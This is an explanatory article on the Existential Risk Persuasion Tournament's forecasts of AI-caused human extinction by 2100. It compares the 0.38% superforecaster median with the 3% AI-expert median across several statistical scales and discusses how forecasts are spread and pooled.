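# How large is the gap between superforecasters and experts on the risk of human extinction from AI?

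## Where do the 0.4% and 3% figures come from?

The 0.4% and 3% figures are estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Both come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The median estimate was 0.4% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Among specialists in AI it was 3%, about eight times as high. Published guesses at the chance that AI kills everyone, or nearly everyone, range from less than 0.001% to 10% or more.

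### The people and the procedure

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at FRI, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and COVID-19 had made at least one of those risks vivid. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he and Tetlock could not find any systematic attempt to put the same questions about such risks to a large group of people.

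They ended up with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a post written with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (FRI's companion post on the AI results has the two numbers the wrong way round.)

The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research. Over a year or two, they had very accurately predicted things such as foreign election results and the price of gold. FRI recruited them with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and Karger also wrote to many of them personally.

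Finding the experts took more work. The organisers contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, a third person settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. The final 80 were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, plus 15 people who study long-run risks in general.

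The participants were not a random sample, and some people did not take part for reasons that affect the result. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't think the risks were serious and would rather not spend time on them. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts preferred working on the dangers to spending about 50 hours forecasting them. Both kinds of absence would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Recruiting through organisations devoted to existential risk could easily have had the opposite effect, since people who take such jobs tend to be worried already.

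The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that each included both superforecasters and experts, and asked for another revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Everyone had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing, and they produced more than five million words in total.

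It is hard to pay people for accuracy on a question that won't be settled until 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for every question with a date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say. The closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the score. The method therefore directly rewards predicting other people's answers. There is some evidence that people who do this well are also good at ordinary short-range forecasting, but whether the link holds over eight decades is unknown. FRI also paid separate cash prizes for useful comments and explanations, which teammates judged.

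### The question

FRI spent about six months on definitions. Karger explained that earlier writing had used "AI risk" to mean anything from people being annoyed by AI to AI wiping out humanity, so two people could give very different numbers without disagreeing. XPT participants got about three pages on what counted.

Participants estimated "the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction", giving separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction included any outcome in which AI would "reduce the global population below 5,000", even if a few thousand people survived. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would not count, because some 80 million people would still be alive.

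That second kind of event fell under a separate question about catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than AI extinction, as they had to, because almost any route to extinction by 2100 would involve a catastrophe first.

### How to read the numbers

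A *probability* measures how likely something is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and people usually write it as a percentage. If you draw a marble without looking from a bag of one red and three white marbles, the probability that it is red is 25%.

*Odds* express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the red marble, they are 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. When a probability is small, the odds are nearly equal to it. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, and 0.38% means odds of about 1 to 262.

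The *median* is the middle answer when a group's answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose five people say 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 5% and 40%. The median is 0.4%, while the average is a little over 9%. If the last person says 90% instead, the average rises to about 19%, but the median stays the same. Medians are therefore useful when a few people hold extreme views. But a median of 3% doesn't show that people agreed on 3%, and the answers within each group varied a great deal.

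### The results

Hadshar's post on the AI results, co-written with FRI, gives the final medians for AI extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, usually rounded to 0.4%, and 3% among 29 AI experts. The expert median is a single person's answer from October 2022, the fifteenth of the 29 when ranked by size. The superforecaster median is midway between the forty-fourth and forty-fifth answers.

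The 3% figure comes only from the AI specialists. FRI uses "domain experts" to mean specialists in the risk being forecast, so the domain experts on nuclear war are the nuclear specialists. They gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.07%. When FRI pooled experts from all the fields and asked about extinction from any cause, the figure was 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters. These all-cause figures are easy to confuse with the ones for AI. At one point in the interview, Karger, speaking from memory, gives 6% and 1% as the tournament's result for AI.

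Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed members of the public, mostly college graduates in Britain and the United States. In their first answers, they put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the figures from the two groups of forecasters.

In the first stage, before any discussion, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. After months of argument, the experts' median had halved. The superforecasters' median had also fallen, by about a quarter, which moved it further from the experts'. The ratio between the two medians fell from 12 to just under 8, entirely because the experts' median fell.

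Karger puts little weight on this shift. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats each forecast as independent, and these people had spent the summer talking to one another. News about AI safety during those months may also have contributed. Some of the exchanges Karger read during the tournament made no progress. An expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Other exchanges ended with someone conceding that they had missed a consideration. Overall, though, the groups failed to converge. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) call this their most puzzling scientific question, because the participants stood to gain by persuading each other.

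### Opinions from 2022

Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The figures therefore reflect what the two groups believed just before AI chatbots became widely used, and neither group has revised them as part of the tournament since. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) treats the XPT as the gold standard for estimates of biological catastrophe, but adds that this doesn't make its forecasts correct.

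Nobody can check the AI extinction figures yet, and even the outcome in 2100 may not show much about which group was more accurate. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and the experts' 3% implies 97%. The first is 1.03 times the second, so survival would favour the superforecasters only slightly. Extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, would favour the experts by a factor of nearly eight.

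The shorter-run questions offer an indirect test. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

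Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. FRI looked at four measures: three standard tests for language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the gold medal a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

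The four results modestly favor the experts. They all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to less than four separate tests. Correctly predicting how fast AI improves is also different from correctly predicting whether it kills people. FRI found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, meaning that better short-run forecasters were neither more nor less worried.

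The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI plans to use the batch to see whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from those who don't.

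## How far apart are they in percentage points, ratios and log-odds?

The experts' estimate of 3% is 2.62 percentage points higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 7.9 times as large. The disagreement may seem much smaller to someone who hears only the difference in points than to someone who hears only the ratio.

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about whether to compare probabilities in percentage points, ratios or log-odds. A drug trial produces two probabilities, such as the chance of a stroke with and without the drug. The methods for comparing them apply to a pair of forecasts with little change.

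### The arithmetic

The odds of extinction are 0.00381 using the superforecasters' figure and 0.0309 using the experts'. The experts' odds are therefore 8.1 times the superforecasters'. This *odds ratio* is close to the ratio of the probabilities, 7.9, because both probabilities are small.

*Log-odds* are the logarithms of the odds. The natural logarithm of 0.00381 is −5.57 and that of 0.0309 is −3.48, so the two groups are 2.09 apart. Logarithms to base 2 are easier to picture, because each unit, called a bit, doubles the odds. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of 8.1, or about 2 × 2 × 2, so the gap is 3.0 bits.

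Rounding 0.38% to 0.4% makes the gap look slightly smaller on every scale:

| Measure of the gap | Using 0.38% | Using 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Ratio of probabilities | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Odds ratio | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Difference in log-odds (natural) | 2.09 | 2.04 |
| Difference in log-odds (bits) | 3.02 | 2.95 |

Hadshar rounds in the other direction and describes the experts' figure as around 10 times the superforecasters'. The 3% is also a suspiciously round number. The ratio would have been 5.3 with an expert median of 2% and 10.5 with a median of 4%, so the decimal places in the table illustrate how the scales behave and are not precise measurements of opinion.

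### The same gap at other probabilities

Few people have much feeling for the difference between 0.38% and 3%. It helps to start from a more familiar probability and move the same distance on each scale:

| Starting probability | Add 2.62 points | Multiply the probability by 7.9 | Multiply the odds by 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.63% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 3.62% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 79% | 47% |
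| 50% | 52.6% | impossible | 89% |
| 90% | 92.6% | impossible | 98.6% |

Superforecasters and experts are 2.6 percentage points apart, which is the same as the distance from 50% to 52.6% and would barely count as a change of mind. In log-odds, they are as far apart as 50% and 89%, which is the difference between having no idea and being fairly confident.

The table also shows that ratios and percentage points can give impossible probabilities. Multiplying any probability above 12.7% by 7.9 gives more than 100%, and subtracting 2.62 points from the superforecasters' figure gives a negative number. The odds ratio works from any starting point except 0% and 100%, since odds can be any positive number.

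The choice of scale affects whether the tournament seems to have brought the groups closer together. Before any discussion, the median was 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, a gap of 5.5 percentage points, or 3.7 bits in log-odds. By the end, the gap was 2.62 points, or 3.0 bits. It had more than halved in points but shrunk by less than a fifth in bits, because the experts' median fell by about one bit and the superforecasters' also fell, by 0.4. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament results, that neither side materially moved the other's views. That fairly describes the change in log-odds, but it would seem odd to a reader who looked only at the points.

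### Counting extinction or survival

The ratio is 7.9 only if you compare the probabilities of extinction. The same forecasts imply survival probabilities of 99.62% and 97%, and the ratio between those is 1.03.

In a 1958 paper, Mindel Sheps asked whether doctors should count the living or the dead. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) takes its question and title from that paper. The problem has lasted because a medical trial can usually report either deaths or recoveries, and there's often no obvious reason to prefer one.

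The gap in odds is the same size for survival as for extinction. The odds of survival are about 262 to 1 on the superforecasters' figure and 32.3 to 1 on the experts', again a factor of 8.1. In log-odds, switching from extinction to survival changes the two figures from −5.57 and −3.48 to 5.57 and 3.48, which are still 2.09 apart. The difference in percentage points also stays the same size and only changes sign.

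Shannin and Brumback (2021) prove in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* that this holds for any pair of probabilities. They also show that the odds ratio always equals the ratio for the event multiplied by the ratio for its opposite, which here gives 7.895 × 1.027 = 8.108.

Comparing the chances of escaping harm, instead of the chances of harm, can also change which of two gaps is larger. In an example from Shannin and Brumback, an exposure raises a risk from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. Women seem worse affected, because their risk rises by half and men's by less than a third. But if we compare the shares who escape, men seem worse affected, because their share falls by a factor of three, from 30% to 10%, while women's falls only from 80% to 70%. When Shannin and Brumback drew the four risks at random, the two comparisons gave different answers one time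 in six.

The survival ratio can still show how large a danger the superforecasters would have to be missing, if the two groups agree on everything else. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model based on Russian roulette, in which pulling the trigger of a six-chamber gun with one bullet multiplies a person's chance of surviving the year by five sixths, however healthy they were beforehand. Similarly, suppose someone accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% but then learns of a separate danger from AI that this estimate leaves out. The extra danger would need a 2.63% chance of killing everyone to bring the total to the experts' 3%, because 99.62% × 97.37% = 97%.

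### Points and ratios in decisions

Percentage points are the right scale for expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of losing nearly all of them means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means about 240 million. The difference is about 210 million, or 2.62% of 8 billion. It would be the same if the groups had forecast 50% and 52.62%.

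Ratios matter when a safety measure would remove a fixed share of the risk. Suppose a measure would prevent one in ten AI extinctions that would otherwise happen. It would lower the risk by 0.038 percentage points if the superforecasters are right and by 0.3 points if the experts are right, so its benefit would be 7.9 times as large if the experts are right.

The stroke data that Colnet and colleagues use have the same pattern. Blood-pressure drugs cut the five-year risk of a stroke by about 40%, both for patients whose risk was 1.5% and for patients whose risk was 20%. That prevents 6 strokes per 1,000 low-risk patients and 80 per 1,000 higher-risk patients. The relative effect is the same in both groups, but the absolute benefit is about 13 times larger in the higher-risk group because its starting risk is about 13 times higher.

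Not every measure removes a fixed share of the risk, though. If a measure blocked one route to disaster and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points whichever group was right, its benefit would be the same under both estimates, and the ratio of 7.9 would not affect whether it was worthwhile.

### Log-odds and evidence

Log-odds measure how much evidence separates two opinions. The reason comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after learning something new. Let H be the hypothesis that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and let E be a new piece of evidence. The revised probability of H is

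P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) means the chance of seeing the evidence if H is true. The rule works the same way for the opposite hypothesis, that AI doesn't cause extinction:

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H gets rid of P(E) and leaves

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It says how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

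new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

Evidence with a given likelihood ratio shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, whatever their starting probability, but it moves someone who started at 50% by many more percentage points than someone who started at 0.38%.

Moving from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio equal to the odds ratio, 8.1. At 0.38%, 38 out of 10,000 possible futures end in extinction by AI. Suppose some warning sign would appear in 81% of those 38 futures and in 10% of the other 9,962. It would then appear in about 31 futures that end in extinction and 996 that don't, so seeing it would raise the probability of extinction to 31 out of 1,027, or 3%. Someone starting from the experts' figure would need equally strong evidence against extinction to come down to 0.38%.

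Moving from the superforecasters' odds to the experts' takes evidence of about eight to one, or 3 bits, which is not an enormous amount. Three heads in a row favor a two-headed coin over a fair one by exactly eight to one. Arbital's tutorial *Bayes' rule* describes an HIV screening test whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500, or nearly 9 bits, which is about three times the gap between the two groups.

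Three independent observations, each twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, would raise a superforecaster's estimate from 0.38% to 0.76%, then 1.5%, then 2.96%. They would raise an estimate of 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. Three news stories about the same laboratory accident would count as only one observation, because they aren't independent.

Alan Turing used this way of adding up evidence in his codebreaking during the Second World War. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) that Turing named the unit for a factor of ten a *ban*, after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the codebreakers' scoring sheets. A tenth of a ban was a *deciban*, and Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person could notice. The gap between the tournament's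 two medians is 9.1 decibans.

Turing also noticed that the likelihood ratio against a true hypothesis averages exactly 1. So if AI will not cause extinction, the chance that the evidence favors extinction by 8.1 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 8.1, or about 12%. A higher chance would push the average above 1. A superforecaster who starts at 0.38% and handles evidence perfectly is therefore unlikely to be misled into reaching 3%.

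Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.1 would move a member of one group to the other group's forecast. Such evidence may not exist, and the two groups might not agree on its likelihood ratio if they saw it.

### Two measures that make the gap look small

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much a forecaster should expect to lose in logarithmic score by using the wrong probability. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

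A forecast's logarithmic score is the natural log of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in *nats*. If AI causes extinction, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% scores −5.57 and the experts' forecast of 3% scores −3.51, a difference of 2.07 nats in the experts' favor. If it doesn't, the scores are −0.004 and −0.030, a difference of 0.027 nats in the superforecasters' favor. If the true chance of extinction is 3%, the superforecasters would score 0.036 nats lower than the experts on average (3% of 2.07 minus 97% of 0.027). If the true chance is 0.38%, the experts would score 0.019 nats lower on average.

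The two answers differ because Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which forecast is treated as correct. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that it isn't a true distance because of this asymmetry. Underestimating a rare disaster brings a large penalty on the few occasions when it happens, while overestimating it brings a small penalty nearly every time.

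Both numbers are much smaller than the 2.09 nats between the groups' log-odds, which measure the evidence needed to move a forecaster from one group's forecast to the other's. The divergence measures how much evidence people should expect the outcome to provide about which forecast was better. I. J. Good calls this the expected weight of evidence, and Turing calculated it in advance to judge how well a codebreaking procedure would work.

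Learning whether AI had caused human extinction by 2100 would provide, on average, only about 0.16 decibans of evidence if the experts' figure were right, and 0.08 if the superforecasters' were. Ten decibans is a likelihood ratio of ten to one. Accumulating that much evidence would take about 64 independent worlds in the first case and 123 in the second, and we can observe only one.

*Cohen's h* compares two proportions. It converts each proportion to an angle, equal to twice the arcsine of its square root, and subtracts one angle from the other. For the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, the angles are 0.348 and 0.123 radians, so h is 0.22. The largest possible value is 3.14. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

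Researchers often use Cohen's h to decide how many people to include in a study, because random variation is about equally large across most of its scale. It stretches differences near zero, but less than log-odds do. Starting from 50%, an increase as large as the gap between the two groups leads to 61% if the gap is measured in h (0.22), 52.6% if it is measured in percentage points, and 89% if it is measured in log-odds.

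How the gap is labelled depends on the method. *How big is a big odds ratio?* (Chen, Cohen and Chen, 2010) converts odds ratios into Cohen's d, which measures the distance between two groups in standard deviations. When the lower risk is 1%, an odds ratio of 6.71 corresponds to a d of 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. The tournament gap, with an odds ratio of 8.1, would exceed that. But the superforecasters' figure is 0.38%, and the same conversion at that risk gives a d of 0.79, just below the threshold. A reference table from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, sets the threshold for "large" at an odds ratio of 9.0, so it would also class the gap as medium.

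Researchers developed these labels for things like drug effects and differences in test scores. They indicate how easily a study could detect a difference, or how much two groups overlap. Neither has much to do with whether a 2.62-point difference in the chance of extinction is important, so an h of 0.22 is not a good reason to dismiss the disagreement.

### Do log-odds exaggerate differences near zero?

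Arbital recommends log-odds partly because they stretch out the ends of the probability scale. In percentage points, 1% is about as far from one in a million as 11% is from 10%. Most people would say the first gap is much bigger, and in log-odds it is.

A reader's comment on the same page calls this dangerously misleading. The reader argues that raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ hardly matters to anyone, whereas raising it from 1% to 10% often does. In log-odds, the two changes are almost the same size. The first is 3.3 bits, slightly more than the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

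One reply, in another comment, is that a tenfold increase in probability is the same increase wherever it starts, and you only have to remember where you are on the scale before making a decision. Bayes' rule supports this. Evidence that raises a probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ is about as strong as evidence that raises another from 1% to 10%. The first change doesn't matter in practice because the event remains absurdly unlikely, but that concerns the stakes, which percentage points already measure. The objection works against using a gap in bits to decide how much to care, but not against using bits to measure evidence.

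Research on scoring rules gives the logarithmic scale some further support. Bickel notes that the logarithmic score is the only one consistent with using likelihood ratios to decide how much to trust different forecasters. A score is "proper" if forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. According to an old theorem, under certain conditions the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the theorem holds under weaker conditions than originally assumed.

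The theorem applies only to questions with three or more possible answers, and the tournament's question has two, extinction or no extinction. With two answers, Bickel finds that the logarithmic score and its main alternatives always rank forecasters in the same order on any single question. The theorem therefore doesn't support the argument from Bayes' rule here.

Under the quadratic score, one of those alternatives, the expected loss from using the wrong probability depends only on the difference in percentage points. A forecaster who says 0.38% when the truth is 3% does as badly on average as one who says 50% when the truth is 52.62%. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first forecaster does about 26 times worse. Someone who doesn't want small errors about rare disasters to count for too much may prefer the quadratic score, but it also gives only a small penalty to a forecast of exactly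 0% when the true risk is 2.62%.

Log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in the lower forecast, and forecasters may not be able to distinguish very small probabilities. If the superforecasters' median had been 0.3%, the gap would have been 2.7 points and 3.4 bits. At 0.5%, their median before any discussion, it would have been 2.5 points and 2.6 bits. The gap in points hardly changes, but the odds ratio drops from 10.3 to 6.2. Measuring this disagreement in log-odds therefore assumes that the superforecasters meant something by the difference between 0.3% and 0.5%.

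## How well do the two medians represent their groups?

Superforecasters' individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI varied far more than the two groups' medians differ. The experts' median is 7.9 times the superforecasters', but the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

### The spread within each group

The superforecasters' individual forecasts, which FRI published, varied widely. Half of the 88 superforecasters put the chance at 0.38% or less, and at least a tenth put it below 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. The lowest answer above zero was around 1 in 100 billion.

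The 29 AI experts' answers were higher than the superforecasters' and closer together. Two experts gave figures far below everyone else's. The other 27 ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty, spaced roughly evenly on a scale where each step multiplies the probability by ten. As a rough guide, if the spacing were exactly even, the median would be 2.4%, not far from the actual 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers (the *interquartile range*) would run from about 0.4% to 16%. About one expert in four would then have given a figure no higher than the superforecasters' median.

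The 15 specialists in long-run risks agreed most closely, but even their answers differed by a factor of between 10 and 100.

Across the whole tournament, 163 people answered the question. Leaving out those who said zero, the most sceptical 5% gave less than about 1 in a million and the most worried 5% gave more than about 37%, a spread of 37 percentage points, or 19 bits in log-odds. On both scales, that spread is much larger than the gap between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts, which is 2.62 percentage points, or 3 bits.

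A fairer test of overlap is to pick one expert and one superforecaster at random and compare their figures. The expert's would be higher half the time if the groups didn't differ, and every time if they didn't overlap. If each group's answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread as wide as the whole tournament's, the expert's figure would be higher about 65% of the time. With a narrower spread, in which one standard deviation is a factor of ten, it would be higher about 74% of the time. The real distributions are lopsided, so these percentages are approximate, but the superforecaster would give the higher figure in roughly three pairs out of ten.

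### How far chance could have moved the medians

A group's median can be meaningful even when its members disagree widely, because with enough people you can estimate it quite precisely. That is difficult here because one of the groups has only 29 people.

If FRI had drawn its experts at random from a large population of similar experts, each one would be equally likely to fall above or below that population's true median. The number below it would then behave like the number of heads in 29 coin tosses. Eight heads or fewer comes up about 1.2% of the time, and so does 21 or more, so the true median would lie between the 9th and 21st lowest of the 29 answers with about 98% confidence. The next narrower interval falls just short of 95%. If the answers had the even spacing described above, the 98% interval would run from about 0.5% to 12%. For the 88 superforecasters, the 95% interval runs from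 the 35th lowest answer to the 54th, which is a much smaller share of the group.

FRI's survey of participants after the tournament suggests that the medians shift easily. Hadshar reports the tournament forecasts of only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who completed the survey. Their medians were 0.225% and 2%. Excluding the ten superforecasters and eight experts who did not complete it lowered both medians by a third or more, even though nobody had changed a forecast.

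Removing ten of the 88 superforecasters lowered their median from 0.38% to 0.225%. A removal of that size can shift the median by at most five places, so an answer of 0.225% or lower lies within five places of the original median, and the lower end of the 95% interval must also be 0.225% or lower. The experts' median fell too, so the ratio between the medians rose only from 7.9 to 8.9, while the gap shrank from 2.62 to 1.8 percentage points.

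FRI's confidence intervals look tighter than this. For extinction from any cause, the upper limit was about twice the lower limit for superforecasters and about three times for experts. This is partly because the expert sample was larger, since it included specialists in every field. Another reason is that the interval around a median depends only on the answers near the middle, however extreme the rest are, and those answers cluster because people choose the same few round numbers.

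The gap probably isn't just a fluke of who happened to sign up. If two groups of 88 and 29 people didn't really differ, the share of pairs in which the expert's figure is higher would fall outside the range of 38% to 62% by chance about one time in twenty. The rough estimates of 65% and 74% are both outside that range, though the lower one is only just outside. The calculation also treats the answers as independent, which they weren't after months of discussion.

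A confidence interval accounts for chance in which people were sampled, but not for how FRI recruited its experts. About 42% of the experts, across all fields, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. We can't tell from the intervals whether AI specialists who would never sign up for such a tournament would give the same answers.

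### The best predictors of other people's answers

The gap is much smaller among those who best predicted what the other participants would say. For the top fifth of each group on that measure, Hadshar gives medians of 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for 5 AI experts. The experts' median is 2.7 times as high, a difference of 0.15 percentage points.

The 0.24% figure is the median answer of five people, which is a tiny sample. Still, it means that at least three of the 29 AI experts were less worried than the median superforecaster.

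If people with this skill also predict the distant future more accurately, which FRI considers plausible, the lower forecasts deserve extra weight. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small social circle who have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may come from knowing each other.

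### Medians and averages

Extreme answers have little effect on the median, which protects it from careless forecasts like some of those in the tournament. One participant remembered people giving a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone predicting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. But the median also discards any knowledge behind the extreme forecasts.

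The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by their number. The *geometric mean* of n answers is the nth root of their product, so for five answers it is the fifth root. Two invented groups of five illustrate how much the choice matters. Group A answers 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 10%. Group B answers 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%.

| Way of averaging | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference in points |
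|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.4% | 3% | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 8.8% | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.33% | 2.5% | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.34% | 2.6% | 7.8 | 2.3 |

Switching from medians to arithmetic means halves the ratio between the groups and more than doubles the difference in percentage points, even though the individual forecasts are the same. In group A, the person who said 10% accounts for 87% of the arithmetic mean.

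The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. Suppose the lowest answer in group A were one in a billion instead of 0.01%. The median would stay the same and the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but both geometric means would fall by a factor of ten. A single answer of zero would bring them to zero. Seven people in the tournament did give zero for AI extinction, six of them superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds and any multiple of zero is zero. These seven probably meant "too small to bother with", but anyone calculating a geometric mean has to drop their zeros or replace them with an invented number.

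The published forecasts allow a comparison of different averages for all participants together, including superforecasters and every kind of expert but excluding forecasts of zero. When the forecasts are converted to a constant yearly risk from 2023 to 2100, the median is 0.013%, the arithmetic mean 0.12% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. Over 78 years, these risks amount to 1.0%, 8.9% and 0.43%. Averaging the century-long forecasts directly would give an arithmetic mean somewhat below 8.9%. The choice of average can therefore change the result by more than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

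Other surveys of opinion about AI have the same skew. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

For ordinary forecasts, the choice between mean and median seldom matters. The Philadelphia Fed's *Battle of the Forecasts* (2021) compared the two in its long-running survey of economists and found generally no difference in accuracy for unemployment, growth or inflation. That finding may not apply to forecasts of extinction risk from AI, which can differ by a factor of a million, far more than economists' forecasts of next year's unemployment rate.

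In the tournament itself, using arithmetic means instead of medians would probably make the ratio between the groups smaller and the difference in points larger, as in the invented example. The experts' mean must be well above 3%, since a single answer of 90% adds 3.1 points to the average of 29 people. Geometric means would probably make the ratio larger, because the superforecasters gave more answers that were extremely low. If nine of the 88 superforecasters answered 1 in 5 million instead of 0.4%, that alone would cut the group's geometric mean by almost two thirds.

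### The dispute over pooling

Many researchers who study how to combine forecasts recommend the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging everyone's log-odds. One argument for it is how it handles new evidence. Suppose two forecasters, one at 0.1% and one at 10%, both accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of eight to one. If each of them updates first, they move to 0.8% and 47%, and the arithmetic mean is 24%. If you average them first, you get 5.05%, and updating that gives 30%. The order shouldn't matter, but with the arithmetic mean it does. The geometric mean of odds gives 7.8% either way, because multiplying everyone's odds by eight also multiplies their geometric mean by eight. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*, and no other pooling method has it except weighted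 versions of this one.

Supporters also argue that arithmetic means waste information. Suppose an outsider with no special knowledge puts a risk at 10% and an insider puts it at 1 in 1,000. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the mean would still be about 5%, even though the insider's estimate is a tenth as large. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

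Some evidence also comes from real forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A later comparison used about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average logarithmic penalty (lower is better) was 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the type of average.

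It's a stretch to apply these results to human extinction. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it didn't test the methods on forecasts as low as the superforecasters' median, let alone 1 in 100 billion. An extremely low number is valuable if it comes from a well-informed insider but mostly noise if someone typed a few zeros to mean "no", and the geometric mean gives both the same weight. Even supporters of the method advise removing badly calibrated outliers or, if you can't identify them, using the median.

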